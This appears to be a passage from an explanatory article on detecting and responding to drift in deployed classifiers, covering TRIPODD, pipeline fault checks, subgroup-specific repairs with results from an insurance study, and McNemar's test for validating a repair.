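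*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) presents TRIPODD, a method that also looks for the features behind a decline but doesn't identify subgroups. It measures how much each feature reduces the classifier's loss when added to various combinations of the other features. It raises an alarm if a feature's contribution differs between old and new labeled data by more than would be expected from shuffled data.

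The tests on real data measured the classifier's average accuracy over time, with retraining after each alarm. With TRIPODD, accuracy was higher than with the best alternative on electricity data (77.6% against 74.7%) but lower on airline data (57.2% against 59.7%). This measure depends on whether retraining happens at useful times, so it is weak evidence of whether each alarm was correct. TRIPODD could help an engineer find a broken feature, but it does not identify which of a hospital's patients are at risk.

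### What to do after an alarm

The readmission study is a good reason to check the data pipeline first. If a fault has changed how a computer system records a feature, labels collected from the faulty records measure the effect of the fault. Retraining the classifier on those records fits it to the faulty data, and it may do worse once engineers repair the pipeline.

Leest and colleagues suggest making such faults visible by recording, for example, how often a join between database tables fails, how old the stored activity data is, and which software version computed each feature. They point out that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect, while even a short delay in updating one feature may do serious damage.

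The method of reproducing faults in the labeled reference data can also help engineers decide which fault to fix first. The method estimates performance with all the current faults, then with all but one of them. The difference is an estimate of how much performance fixing that fault would recover. The main experiments assume that engineers know which faults are present.

If the pipeline is sound, the next step is to label a sample from inside and outside the subgroup. The comparison of error rates then points to different responses:

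| Error rate inside the subgroup | Error rate outside | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | If the overall rate has risen because the subgroup has grown, have people review its records or collect more training examples of that kind. Otherwise, keep the classifier. |
| Higher | Unchanged | Repair the classifier for the subgroup. |
| Unchanged | Higher | Search the new labeled data for other weak subgroups. |
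| Higher | Higher | Retrain for everyone. |

If the error rates inside and outside the subgroup are both unchanged, ordinary retraining may not help much, because the classifier is no worse than before on either group. "Unchanged" should mean that the analyst has enough labels to rule out a rise that matters, not just that a test was not significant.

The insurance study provides some evidence for narrow repairs. Singh and colleagues compared a model retrained for everyone on all features with one that they updated only for the affected subgroup and only with respect to the demographic features. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one, where 50% is chance:

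| Model | Everyone in Louisiana | Subgroup where the original did badly | Subgroup where full retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 59.0% | not given |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0% | 67.3% | 41.8% |
| Updated for the subgroup only | 74.8% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

Both updates helped the people for whom the original model did badly. The main difference is in the last column, where retraining for everyone left the model no better than chance. But that subgroup must be small, because the 95% intervals are wide (25% to 59% for full retraining and 47% to 84% for the narrow update). The overall results are also close, with intervals of 71.0% to 75.0% and 72.8% to 76.8%. This is one study with one dataset, so it does not show that narrow repairs are generally better, but it is a reason to try them and to check every update for subgroups it harms.

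Retraining automatically after every alarm is harder to defend. Dolin and colleagues object that continuous updating needs frequent target values, makes it hard to tell which version of a model produced a decision, and can keep adjusting the model to random fluctuations until its accuracy has dropped without anyone noticing.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless repair look successful. If the analyst repairs the subgroup with the worst measured decline, its error rate will probably be lower in the next batch of data whether or not the repair did anything. She should run the original and repaired classifiers on the same new labeled records, which neither the search nor the repair has used. McNemar's test then compares the classifiers using only the records that exactly one of them gets wrong. If the original gets 60 of these records wrong and the repaired classifier gets the other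 30 wrong, z is about 3.2, which is strong evidence that the repair helped.
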